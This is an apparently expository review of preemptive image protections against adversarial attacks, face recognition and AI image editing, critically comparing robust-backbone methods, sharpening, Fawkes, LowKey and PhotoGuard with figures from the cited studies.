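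Architecture alone is a poor guide to whether two models will respond alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks carry over weakly between a robust and an ordinary model of the same architecture, and more strongly between robust models of different architectures. The paper shares its first author with the five-backbone test, so it isn't fully independent support, but it studies attacks, not protection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that attacks computed on robust models carry over widely, and attributes this to the general features these models use. It adds that ordinary models can also share weaknesses when their architectures are closely related.

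### A more robust backbone is not always a better one

Even if robust training makes backbones useful, the largest relevant test gives an owner little reason to choose the most robust public model. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) computed nine kinds of attack on one set of models and tried the attacked pictures on others. Their CIFAR-10 targets were 12 ordinary models and 66 robust ones. The table shows the average increase in the targets' error rates across the nine attacks, in percentage points.

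| Backbone for the attack | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Least robust of the robust models | 14.7 | 7.2 |
| Median robust model | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| Most robust model | 22.2 | 8.3 |

Against robust targets, attacks built on any of the robust backbones were about three times as effective as attacks built on an ordinary one, though the most robust backbone did slightly worse than the median one. One of the nine attacks, LGV, continues to train the backbone at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect this undoes its robust training. When they ran LGV on the median robust backbone, errors on ordinary targets rose by 85.9 points, far above the average for that backbone. This fits the idea that the kind of training largely determines which other models a network resembles.

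Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 robust CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, split the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used each of the ten as the backbone for all nine attacks against the other robust models. The correlation between a backbone's robustness and the success of its attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and they concluded that the backbone's robustness was not a significant factor.

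The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. With ten backbones, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment would have missed a moderate relationship. But it does show that the most robust model doesn't always make the best backbone.

These results are compatible with the five-backbone test. Switching from ordinary to robust training makes a large difference to transfer, but further gains in robustness make little or none. An owner does better to measure the cosines between several candidate backbones and a range of public robust models, because a leaderboard score is a poor guide to them. The owner can't access the platform's own model, but if it is robust, it may resemble the public ones.

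### Attackers need one weakness and defenders must cover them all

Fenaux and colleagues tested attacks, and results about attacks apply only partly to protection. An attack succeeds if the target misreads a single altered picture, but a preemptive defence must work for every picture within the attacker's budget.

In the worked example, an attacker who knows the target can step along the target's own gradient, where the cosine is always 1. With a budget of 8/255, this adds 0.52 to the loss. The owner's earlier step, made on a backbone with a cosine of 0.49, removed only 0.26. A picture that began at a loss of 0.60 therefore ends at 0.87, compared with 1.12 without protection, but this is still above the safe threshold of 0.693 from Moon and colleagues' proof. A picture that began at 0.40 would end at 0.67 and be safe, whereas without protection it would have reached 0.92. Partial alignment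 is thus enough for pictures that need only a small reduction in loss, which fits the partial recoveries on unseen robust networks.

The example also shows why the target's own robustness matters. If the target's gradient were ten times as long, the attacker would raise the loss ten times as much. The owner's change would also lower the loss ten times as much at first, but the loss can't fall below zero, so the extra reduction soon runs out while the attacker's gain does not.

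A model also usually has more than one weak direction. Suppose a target model would classify a cat picture as a dog after a change of length 1.0 in one direction, and as a frog after a change of length 1.2 in a direction at right angles to the first. The attacker can make a change of length 1.5. If the owner pushes the picture a distance of 1.0 away from the dog boundary, that boundary is now 2.0 away, but the frog boundary is still only 1.2 away and the attack succeeds. Someone attacking through another model needs that model to share only one of the two directions with the target, while the owner needs a backbone that reveals both and a single small change that protects against both.

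Attacks transfer easily between ordinary models, but preemptive protection fails on them. In their proof, Wang and colleagues describe ordinary models' gradients as nearly at right angles to those of other models in general, though they report cosines only between ordinary backbones and a robust target. Yet when Fenaux and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ordinary backbones, ordinary targets misclassified 96.6% of the resulting images, compared with 6.0% of the originals. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that served as its own backbone reached a robust accuracy of only 0.6%, even though its gradients were perfectly aligned with the backbone's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of directions open to the attacker.

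## Protection based on an image's high frequencies

A backbone helps only if it is a robust model, and for many tasks nobody has published one. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, give medical imaging as a field where suitable public models are hard to find and training one may cost too much. Two months later, in March 2026, Liang and Pun proposed protecting images by sharpening them, which needs no backbone and can be done in any photo editor.

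The owner computes the protection from the image's own pixel values and a single strength setting. The method doesn't use a classifier to label the image, so a wrong label cannot push the protection towards the wrong class. Liang and Pun ran ten classifiers to test the idea behind the method, but the owner runs none of them.

### Sharpening, pixel by pixel

The frequency of a pattern in a picture is how quickly pixel values change from one pixel to the next. A clear sky that brightens slowly from 180 to 200 across the whole picture is a low-frequency pattern. Fur, grass, the edge of a roof and camera noise change within a pixel or two, so they contain high frequencies.

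Liang and Pun extract the high frequencies with a Laplacian filter, which in its usual form multiplies each value by 8 and subtracts its eight neighbours. The result is zero where all nine values are equal.

Suppose a dark area with a value of 100 meets a lighter area with a value of 140 along a vertical line. A dark pixel beside the line has five dark neighbours and three light ones, so its response is 800 − 920 = −120. A light pixel beside the line gets +120. Pixels further away get zero.

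The protected picture is

x_r = clip(x + α × (K ∗ x))

where x is the original, K is the filter, ∗ means sliding the filter over the picture, and α is the strength. The owner does the following:

1. Slide the filter over the red, green and blue values separately.
2. Multiply every response by α. Liang and Pun tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.25.
3. Add the result to the picture and cut off anything below 0 or above 255.

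At α = 0.05, the two sides of the line move from 100 and 140 to 94 and 146. At α = 0.25, they move to 70 and 170.

Liang and Pun limit how much the attacker can change each pixel but set no such limit on the owner. At α = 0.25, the values beside this fairly soft edge change by 30, almost four times the budget of 8/255 that Moon and Wang and their colleagues gave the owner on CIFAR-10. Sharpening any straight edge with a contrast above about 11 exceeds that budget. This gives the owner a large advantage, because an attacker with 8/255 can reduce the original contrast of 40 to 24, but the sharpened contrast of 100 only to 84.

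### Shared vulnerability and anti-alignment

Liang and Pun start from the protective change an owner would make with complete knowledge. If the owner knew every model that might read the picture, the best change would be the reverse of the average attack on those models:

ideal change = −E[A(x, f)]

Here A(x, f) is the attack on picture x computed directly on model f, and E is the average over all the models. Liang and Pun call this average attack the shared vulnerability. The owner can't compute it without the models, so they looked for a part of it that depends on the picture alone.

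Earlier work had suggested that high frequencies matter for robustness. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training makes models more resistant to high-frequency noise, which suggests that ordinary models are vulnerable to it. The pictures that Frosio and Kautz protected with A5 appear to have stronger texture and contrast than the originals. *OTI* ranks photographs by the strength of the edges within their main object, and attacks succeed more often on those with low scores. In its examples, murky underwater photographs of sturgeon were easier to attack than clear ones taken above water.

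The *OTI* result is only a correlation between pictures. A clear photograph of a sturgeon contains more information about the fish as well as more fine detail, and sharpening a photograph taken in murky water does not restore the missing information. Liang and Pun therefore had to test whether attacks act against a picture's fine detail.

They attacked pictures on ten ordinary ImageNet classifiers, including the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They averaged the ten attacks and measured the cosine between the average and the picture's Laplacian response. A negative cosine, which they call anti-alignment, means the attack tends to lower values where the response is positive and raise them where it is negative. At the edge in the example, such an attack lightens the dark side and darkens the light side, which is the opposite of sharpening.

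The cosine was close to zero when the attack ran for only a few steps or used only one model. With ten models and 1,000 steps, its absolute value reached about 0.2, and about 0.3 in the fifth of the values with the strongest response. The paper is inconsistent about the sign, describing the cosine as significantly negative in the abstract but as rising to 0.2 in its account of the experiment. With the filter written as above, sharpening opposes the attack only if the cosine is negative, so 0.2 must be the absolute value.

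A cosine of 0.2 is far above the value of about 0.003 that chance typically gives for pictures with 150,528 values. But it also means that only 4% of the average attack's squared length lies along the Laplacian response, so Liang and Pun overstate the finding when they call high frequencies a "critical component" of the shared vulnerability.

Averaging also makes the match look closer than it is for a single attack, because it cancels what is specific to each model. If the ten attacks have similar lengths and don't oppose one another, averaging can raise the cosine by a factor of at most the square root of ten, about 3.2, so the typical single attack must have a cosine of at least 0.06. It is probably not much higher, since Liang and Pun describe the single-model figure as near zero.

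Liang and Pun compute this cosine between a picture's detail and the end result of a long attack, so it does not measure alignment with a model's gradient. Their near-zero figure for short attacks suggests that sharpening is almost at right angles to a model's gradient at the original picture. If so, sharpening should barely change models' accuracy on unattacked pictures, and any benefit should appear only under attack. The accuracy results fit both predictions.

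### Results against attacks built on other models

The main experiments use ImageNet-style photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker starts from the sharpened picture, computes the attack on ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 with a budget between 4/255 and 16/255, and then tests the result on 17 other ordinary classifiers. Liang and Pun chose six recent attacks designed to carry over between models. One of them, BSR, shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture while computing gradients so that the attack depends less on one network.

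Sharpening lowered the average success rate of these attacks by 12.7 percentage points. When the attacker combined several models, which usually makes an attack work better on other models, the reduction was 14.7 points. The success rate includes every wrong answer, even those the model would have given without an attack, so these reductions already account for errors caused by sharpening itself.

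The table gives the other results. Mean overlap measures how well a model outlines objects in a street scene, and average precision measures how well it finds and names objects. In the last four rows, α is 0.25.

| Test | Measure | Original pictures | Sharpened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks aiming for a particular wrong label | Attack success (lower is better) | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| Robust target models | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.1% | 10.3% |
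| Street scenes, SegPGD attack | Mean overlap | 35.9% | 37.8% |
| Street scenes, CosPGD attack | Mean overlap | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| Object detection | Average precision | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| 18 ordinary classifiers, no attack | Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 93.4% |

The gain on robust models is small, partly because the attacks rarely worked on them anyway. Robust models may also gain less from this kind of protection because adversarial training already makes them less sensitive to high-frequency noise. The result on ordinary targets is more notable, since protection computed on a backbone did almost nothing for ordinary classifiers in Wang and colleagues' tests. However, their attacker worked directly on the target, which is much harder to defend against.

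Liang and Pun call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true at α = 0.05, where the average fell by only 0.1 points. But the gains marked in their charts are at α = 0.25, where the loss depends on the type of target model. All nine convolutional networks lost between 1.6 and 4.0 points, with DenseNet-161 falling from 95.1% to 91.1%. The nine transformers and related designs ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.6. Liang and Pun suggest that strongly sharpened pictures no longer resemble the ones the models learned from. An owner who doesn't know the platform's model therefore doesn't know how sharpening will affect its accuracy.

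The street-scene results raise doubt about how well the method works when the attacker's model is close to the target. The attacker's segmentation model and one of the targets, FPN, were both built on ResNet-50. Under the SegPGD attack, FPN's overlap was 6.9% without sharpening and 8.5% with it. Liang and Pun attribute the modest gains on this task to attacks that carry over weakly, and say that sharpening helps more when attacks carry over well. But the attack evidently carried over very well to FPN, and sharpening recovered only 1.6 points.

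### Comparison with the backbone methods

Liang and Pun compare sharpened images only with unsharpened ones. They don't test bi-level protection, A5 or MSPD, the defence that Wang and colleagues compute on a robust backbone.

The closest figures for the other methods come from Wang and colleagues' tests with DeCoWA, an attack also designed to transfer between models. Under this attack, the robust WideResNet-94-16 correctly classified 87.8% of unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures, 89.6% of those with bi-level protection and 93.0% of those with MSPD. The pictures, targets and owner's budgets all differ from Liang and Pun's, so the figures don't show which method is better. A fair test would give each method the same average visible change and the same ordinary and robust targets.

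Sharpening is surely faster than MSPD and the bi-level method. Liang and Pun give no time per picture, but the filter needs nine multiplications for each colour value, or about 1.35 million for a 224 by 224 picture, which a phone can do almost instantly. MSPD took 0.26 seconds for an ImageNet picture on Wang and colleagues' data-centre processor, and the bi-level method took far longer.

There is less evidence on visual quality. Liang and Pun show example pictures and argue that sharpening is meant to make pictures look better, so a slightly noticeable change does no harm. They report no numerical measure of quality, whereas Wang and colleagues measured similarity to the original and asked 20 people to judge protected pictures. Sharpening also strengthens noise. If one pixel is 4 brighter than the plain wall around it, its response is 32, and at α = 0.25 it ends up 12 brighter. At α = 0.05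 it ends up only 5.6 brighter. Photographs taken in poor light would probably suffer most at the strengths that protect best.

### What remains without a backbone

Without a backbone, the owner doesn't have to guess which public model resembles the platform's. The owner can also publish one version of the image for a classifier, an object detector and a segmentation model, whereas a backbone method would need a suitable model for each task. The remaining problems come from the attacker and from the platform's processing of the image.

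Liang and Pun do not test attacks computed directly on the target. They assume the attacker has never seen the platform's model, which is reasonable for a commercial service that keeps its model private. But some platforms use public models, and an attacker can submit altered pictures to a private service and learn from the results. The backbone methods barely helped ordinary targets under direct attack, and bi-level protection raised ResNet-56's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points.

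Sharpening may do slightly better because it changes the picture more, but it leaves smooth areas unchanged. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, the attacker can still alter the whole sky. Running PGD on the 18 classifiers that Liang and Pun used would settle the question.

They also don't test an attacker who knows about the sharpening and could easily undo it. The filter is public, and its strength is a single number that can be guessed by trying a few values. At α = 0.25, sharpening multiplies the contrast of the finest patterns by up to four and never weakens any pattern. The attacker can therefore divide each frequency by its sharpening factor and recover the original almost exactly, except near clipped values. Compressing the picture before it reaches the attacker would make the recovery slightly less accurate.

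The attacker then attacks the recovered original as if the owner had done nothing. The altered picture may differ from the published one by much more than 8/255 at edges, so a benchmark that measures the attacker's budget from the published picture would reject it, although a person would see an ordinary, unsharpened photograph. Reversing MSPD is harder because the attacker needs the defender's backbone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attacker with only a similar model could not undo the protection. The owner can therefore protect the image by keeping the backbone secret, which is not possible with a fixed filter.

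Platforms also process pictures before classifying them. Sharpening still helped when Liang and Pun saved the attacked pictures as JPEG files at quality settings of 40 and 70, but shrinking could weaken the protection more. They sharpened pictures at the size a classifier reads, whereas a phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, and a platform would shrink it to a few hundred. Sharpening at full size adds 30 to pixels on one side of an edge and subtracts 30 from the adjacent pixels on the other. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so most of this change cancels out. To prevent this, an owner would need to know what size the platform uses and sharpen over a wider distance to match.

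## Face photographs and commercial recognition services

People who post portraits online usually don't want face-recognition software to identify them. Clearview AI, a private company, collected more than three billion photographs from the web and built a model that can recognise millions of people. A face cloak is a preemptive defence against such services. People alter their portraits slightly before posting them, so that a service that collects the portraits can't recognise them later in other pictures, such as one from a street camera.

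Protection against a commercial service is always mismatched, and it has to work for as long as the service keeps the portrait.

### How a cloak misplaces a face

A recognition system contains a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture of a face into a list of several hundred numbers. The lists should be similar for pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The service computes a list for every photograph it has collected and stores it with a name in a database called the gallery. To identify a new photograph, called the probe, the service computes its list and either looks for the closest entry in the gallery or passes the list to a small classifier trained on the gallery.

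A cloak changes the gallery pictures and not the probe, because the owner can't alter what a street camera records. Suppose an extractor produced only two numbers per picture, giving (1.0, 0.0) for Alice's ordinary photographs and (0.6, 0.4) for Bob's. Alice cloaks the photographs she posts so that the extractor gives (0.1, 0.9), and the service stores that position under her name. When a camera photographs her, the extractor gives (1.0, 0.0). That is 0.57 from Bob's entry and 1.27 from her own, so the service identifies her as Bob.

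If the service runs a different extractor, the cloak may move her pictures only 30% of the way, to (0.73, 0.27). Her own entry is then 0.38 from the probe, closer than Bob's, and the service returns "Alice". A cloak that carries over partially can therefore give no protection, because it works only if it moves a person's pictures farther from the probe than the nearest lookalike's. This is easier in crowded galleries. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reports that its cloaks protected a person 68% of the time when the system covered only two people, and more than 99% when it covered more than six.

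### Fawkes and the choice of backbone

Fawkes, a free tool from the University of Chicago, computes a cloak in three steps.

1. Take a set of candidate people from a public collection of faces and pick the one whose average position is furthest from the owner's photographs. This person is the decoy.
2. Pair each of the owner's photographs with a random photograph of the decoy.
3. Change the owner's pixels over 1,000 rounds so that the picture moves towards its partner in feature space, while a measure of visible difference stays below a limit.

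Shan and colleagues trained four extractors by combining two network designs with two collections of faces. When the owner and the service used the same extractor, the service never recognised the owner. When the extractors differed, the cloaked pictures moved only slightly towards the decoy. Shan and colleagues then trained each extractor further on attacked pictures and computed the cloaks on these robust versions, which raised protection to between 95% and 100% for every pairing. Wang and colleagues later saw a similar benefit from robust backbones when they protected pictures for a robust transformer.

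The researchers also tested commercial services, using 82 photographs of one team member. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs as the gallery and used the other 32, uncloaked, as probes. The table shows how often each service failed to identify the person.

| Service | Cloak from an ordinary backbone | Cloak from a robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
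| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The two backbones share a design and original training data, so the gap on Face++ comes from the extra robust training, though the test used only one face.

Shan and colleagues also tested a service whose extractor was much more robust than the owner's, and protection fell to 64%. A more visible cloak restored it to 100%, but the owner has to apply the cloak before posting the picture.

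### LowKey and the fixed-target gap for faces

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that the Fawkes team had tested commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images. Their own tool pushes each picture as far as possible from its original position on four extractors at once, rather than towards a decoy, and subtracts a penalty for visible change. The extractors use two designs, ResNet-152 and IR-152, a related design common in face recognition. One copy of each was trained with each of two methods, ArcFace and CosFace. LowKey also includes face detection, cropping and resizing in its calculation, since a commercial service will perform these steps before passing the face to its extractor.

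Cherepanova and colleagues computed cloaks on each of eight extractors and tested them on all eight, so their results directly measure the fixed-target gap. The table covers one target, a ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace, and shows how often the right person appeared among the 50 closest gallery pictures. Lower rates mean better protection for the owner. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

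| Backbone for the cloak | Person found | Gap to the matched cloak (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 96.8% | – |
| The target itself (matched) | 0.9% | 0 |
| All four LowKey extractors | 3.1% | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152, ArcFace | 5.2% | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, CosFace | 9.9% | 9.0 |
| IR-152, CosFace | 11.9% | 11.0 |
| IR-152, ArcFace | 41.6% | 40.7 |

With a single backbone, the gap ranges from 4 points to 41. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that cloaks carry over better within a design family and between extractors trained by the same method. The family pattern holds here, but the training method doesn't predict the result for the IR-152 backbones, where the CosFace version did far better than the ArcFace version on an ArcFace target. An owner could hardly have guessed this in advance, which is a good reason to use several backbones. The small gap for the four together makes the cloaks look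 somewhat better than they are, because all eight extractors learned from the same five million photographs and one of the four is closely related to the target.

The commercial test used a public collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom were protected. The Rekognition gallery also held a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service still recognised the protected people.

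| Service and measure | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

LowKey's result is the strongest evidence so far that protection can carry over to a model its designers have never seen. But LowKey visibly changes skin texture and leaves spots on the face. When Cherepanova and colleagues made these changes somewhat less visible, Rekognition found 17.2% of the protected people among the 50 closest matches, up from 2.4%.

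The Fawkes figures are hard to reconcile with the 100% success that its own team reported. The tests involved different numbers of people. How the service matches faces may also matter, since Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes for services that train a classifier on the gallery and describe Rekognition as comparing pictures directly. That can't explain the Azure result, because Azure appears to train on uploaded pictures and still recognised about three quarters of the people Fawkes was supposed to protect.

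### When the service changes its model

In January 2021, two students in the Netherlands repeated the Azure test. Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, cloaked 70 photographs of one of themselves with version 0.3.1 of Fawkes and used 31 others as probes. Azure identified all 31 at every strength setting, although its average confidence fell from 96.6% without a cloak to 79.3% at the highest setting.

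On 28 January 2021 the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed Azure's model. Their experiments suggested that Azure "has been trained to lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in public use. NDTV quoted team member Emily Wenger as saying that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust". In April the team released version 1.0, which computes cloaks on a newer extractor. Such an update helps only with photographs that people haven't posted yet.

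The central argument against face cloaks in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) is that a service can apply later models to old photographs. If it finds a model that resists the cloaks of 2020, it can run that model on the photographs it collected in 2020 and ignore everything posted since. This works because faces change slowly enough that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. New cloaks therefore can't restore the protection that old ones lost, and a cloak has to defeat every model that anyone builds while the owner's face stays recognisable.

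To test this, the researchers cloaked all of one celebrity's gallery photographs and matched uncloaked probes to the closest photograph in the gallery. They did this for 20 celebrities, one at a time. The table shows which cloaks substantially raised the error rate on which extractors.

| Extractor in the service | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
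| WebFace (backbone of Fawkes 0.3) | yes | yes | yes |
| Celeb1M (backbone of Fawkes 1.0) | no | yes | yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | no | yes | yes |
| MagFace (March 2021) | no | no | yes |
| Adapted CLIP (January 2021) | no | no | no |

Fawkes 0.3 worked only on its own backbone, even though the Fawkes team had given that backbone robust training. This conflicts with the near-perfect transfer that Shan and colleagues reported between their own extractors. The matching method may again be part of the reason, because Shan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the gallery. In tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time against such a classifier, but only 73% to 77% against a closest-match search.

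Half a million people had downloaded Fawkes by April 2021, and version 1.0 couldn't restore their privacy. When half of a person's photographs were cloaked with the old version and half with version 1.0, the Celeb1M extractor failed on only 6% of probes, compared with all of them when version 1.0 was used alone.

### How much of the loss is due to time

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present the failures on MagFace and CLIP as evidence that cloaks expire, but the dates only partly support this. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so the cloak already failed on an existing model when it was released. MagFace and Celeb1M are both ResNets trained on the same photographs and differ mainly in training method. The MagFace failure looks like the ordinary mismatch described in earlier sections, and it shows that even a small difference between models can be enough to defeat a cloak.

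Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' result with CLIP depends on how they built the model. CLIP is OpenAI's general model for matching pictures with text, and nobody was known to run a face-recognition service on it. Without adaptation it recognised 83% of uncloaked people, and LowKey raised its error rate from 17% to 29%. Training it on faces lifted its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers then averaged the weights of the two versions, giving 60% of the weight to the trained one. The averaged model was 92% accurate, and LowKey raised its error rate only from 8% to 16%. They describe the service in this scenario as unaware of cloaks and waiting for better models, but a service that looked only at accuracy might well have kept the face-trained version, which LowKey could still fool.

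Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' best evidence about how these defences weaken over time comes from ordinary photographs. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool four classifiers that were current in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on later models. ResNet-101, from December 2015, fell from 76% accuracy to 8%, while the best transformer of October 2020 fell from 83% to 57%. The trend isn't smooth: one model from 2019 fell to 26%, about the same as two from 2017. A loss of 26 points is still considerable, so the researchers overstate the decline when they call the attack nearly ineffective on later models. But an owner who had relied on such a change in 2015 would have lost most of the effect within five years, even if no service had tried to defeat it.

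### Services that train against the cloak

A service doesn't have to wait. Ben Zhao, a member of the Fawkes team, had argued in 2020 that Clearview couldn't overcome cloaking by training on cloaked photographs. He told UChicago CS, his department's news site, that Clearview's model "will not know which photos are cloaked", so the training would only corrupt it.

However, the cloaking tools are public, so a service can make its own labelled examples of cloaked photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photographs of 265 celebrities with Fawkes and LowKey, then trained the WebFace extractor to treat the cloaked and uncloaked pictures of each person alike. Before this training, the extractor failed on 55% to 77% of probes for people with cloaks, compared with 8% for people without them. Afterwards, the cloaks gave no protection, even to people whose photographs had not been used in the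 training. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can adapt to the new model, because the cloak on a photograph does not change after publication.

Researchers trained a detector that recognised cloaked pictures with 99.8% accuracy, and one trained only on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey pictures almost as well. A service could use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs and rely on any uncloaked ones it holds. A single uncloaked photograph in the gallery considerably weakened the protection. Most adults had photographs online before these tools existed, so a service may already hold uncloaked ones.

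Giving each user's cloak a secret random element might stop a service from learning to undo it from the public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a cloak an open problem and note that it would still be vulnerable to better models. They conclude that people need legislation more than software.

Shan and colleagues, who built Fawkes, had conceded part of this from the start, writing in 2020 that they were "under no illusion that this proposed system is itself future-proof". After the critique, Wenger, Shan and two colleagues from the team published *SoK* (2021), a survey of 30 proposals against face recognition. It states that no existing tool protects people over the long term, and that a service that keeps adapting may always win against tools that corrupt its gallery. Researchers had tested only 12 of the 30 proposals against a real recognition service. *SoK* still rates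 gallery cloaks as promising if people could apply them to all their pictures, which few could do. For reliable, lasting protection, it proposes either cloaks with a mathematical guarantee, which A5 offers only for a known classifier, or methods that don't depend on small changes to pictures, such as stopping companies from collecting the photographs.

The two sides differ mostly on whether temporary protection is worth having. In 2021 Wenger spoke of a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure, according to UChicago CS, and argued that tools like Fawkes give people some power where the law leaves gaps. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that people who trust a cloak may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and end up worse off. That seems right for anyone who would be harmed by recognition years later. For someone who already has many portraits online, a cloak probably neither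 helps nor harms much. Fawkes could still be downloaded in early 2026, but its effect on current systems is unclear, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*.

### Resizing and compression

A platform also alters an uploaded picture before it reaches the recogniser. This processing can weaken a cloak even when the recogniser uses the model the cloak was built on, so tests have to vary the model and the processing separately. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used faces already cropped to a standard position and size, so none of the losses they measured can come from a platform's processing. An actual service could weaken a cloak more than they found.

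Shan and colleagues ran the opposite test, giving the service the owner's own extractor and altering the cloaked pictures. Blurring left protection above 98% while lowering the system's accuracy on other people by up to 18%. JPEG compression, which is standard for photographs online, weakened the cloak somewhat but harmed ordinary recognition more. LowKey also survived compression. When Cherepanova and colleagues saved the protected pictures as JPEG files, Rekognition found 3.8% of the protected people among the 50 closest matches, up from 2.4%, and Azure recognised 0.2%, up from 0.1%. These increases are small compared with the 41-point gap between backbones.

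Compression and blurring mostly remove fine detail, so cloaks can hold up better by storing their signal elsewhere. LowKey optimises each picture together with a blurred copy, which favours broad, smooth changes. Cherepanova and colleagues had the service blur every picture first. The service then recognised 13% to 23% of people whose cloaks were computed without the blurred copy, and at most 1% of those whose cloaks were computed with it. Zhang and colleagues describe several later filters, including APF and Low-Mid AP, that also move the signal into frequencies that survive processing.

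Image size has a larger effect. The main LowKey test on commercial services used small pictures, but Cherepanova and colleagues also tried full-size photographs of ten people. With the same number of optimisation steps, Rekognition's closest match was right for 11% of probes, up from 0.6% in the main test, and the right person was among the 50 closest matches for 32.5%. Azure recognised nobody. The two tests used different photographs and different numbers of people, so the comparison is loose. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the services' own detection, alignment and resizing, which change a large picture more than a small one. As with sharpening, shrinking a picture can average out part of the protective change. Owners can avoid some of this by shrinking their photographs before cloaking them.

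In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also consider face restoration, a more aggressive kind of processing in which software rebuilds a clean face from a damaged picture. They treat restoration and a change of recogniser as separate threats and want future benchmarks to include both. They find little evidence from outside controlled tests, although they say one filter, SocialGuard, has worked against live commercial services.

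The Shan and Cherepanova teams both uploaded cloaked photographs directly to the recognition services, and imitated compression in the laboratory instead of sending the photographs through a social network first. A journalist tried cloaked photographs on Facebook for a column published as CapeTowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020). That test is weak evidence about normal use, because Shan had made the changes as extreme as possible so that the experiment would work, and Fawkes wasn't designed to hide a person in a single photograph. The changes were also easy to see. The decoy is usually someone of the opposite sex, so women appeared to have moustaches and men eye shadow.

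*SoK* suggests that platforms could apply cloaks themselves. A platform could cloak photographs after its own resizing and compression, so those steps wouldn't weaken the cloak, and it could also cover photographs that friends post. It still wouldn't know which extractor an outside company will run, and it may not want the cloaked images on its pages. Janssen and Carton built a prototype website to see whether a social network could offer Fawkes. They found that one photograph took 90 seconds on a laptop at the weakest setting, and that the strongest setting left blue spots that looked like bruises.

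## Protection against AI image editing, on open models and commercial services

Face cloaks make a recognition system confuse one person with another. Other protections target AI editors, which alter a photograph according to a typed instruction such as "put this man in a prison cell". Such a protection works if the edits come out damaged or bear little relation to the original. The owner has to compute the protective change to the photograph using a particular editor, but whoever misuses the photograph may use a different one.

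### How an editor works and where PhotoGuard interferes

Most openly available editors are latent diffusion models. They work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, because working on every pixel would take far more computing. An edit with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, goes roughly like this:

1. An encoder compresses the picture. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and its latent has 16,384.
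2. The program adds random noise to the latent, which hides most of the detail but leaves some of the layout.
3. A denoiser, the largest of the networks, removes the noise over several dozen steps. The instruction steers each step through a mechanism called cross-attention, which links words to regions of the picture.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent back into a picture.

PhotoGuard, a 2023 tool from some of the researchers behind unadversarial examples, has two versions. The simpler one, the encoder attack, interferes with step 1. It looks for the change δ that minimises

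|E(x + δ) − E(b)|²

where E is the encoder, x is the photograph and b is a plain black picture. The budget is often 16/255, and PhotoGuard finds the change with PGD. The protected photograph looks nearly the same to a person, but its latent resembles that of a black rectangle. The denoiser then has little of the man to preserve, so the prison cell may contain a stranger or a smear.

The other version, the diffusion attack, computes gradients through the whole editor, which takes much more time and memory. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, measured 212 seconds and 31 GB of graphics memory per picture for the diffusion attack, compared with 8 seconds and 6.5 GB for the encoder attack.

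### Editors that share an encoder

The encoder attack does not use the denoiser, so two editors with the same encoder compute the same distorted latent from the protected photograph, even if their denoisers are very different. An editor with a different encoder computes a different latent, which may be close to the one it would compute from the original photograph.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same encoder. So does InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows instructions such as "make it a sunset", because its developers retrained only the denoiser of version 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3 has a new encoder, and its denoiser is a transformer instead of the convolutional network in the older versions.

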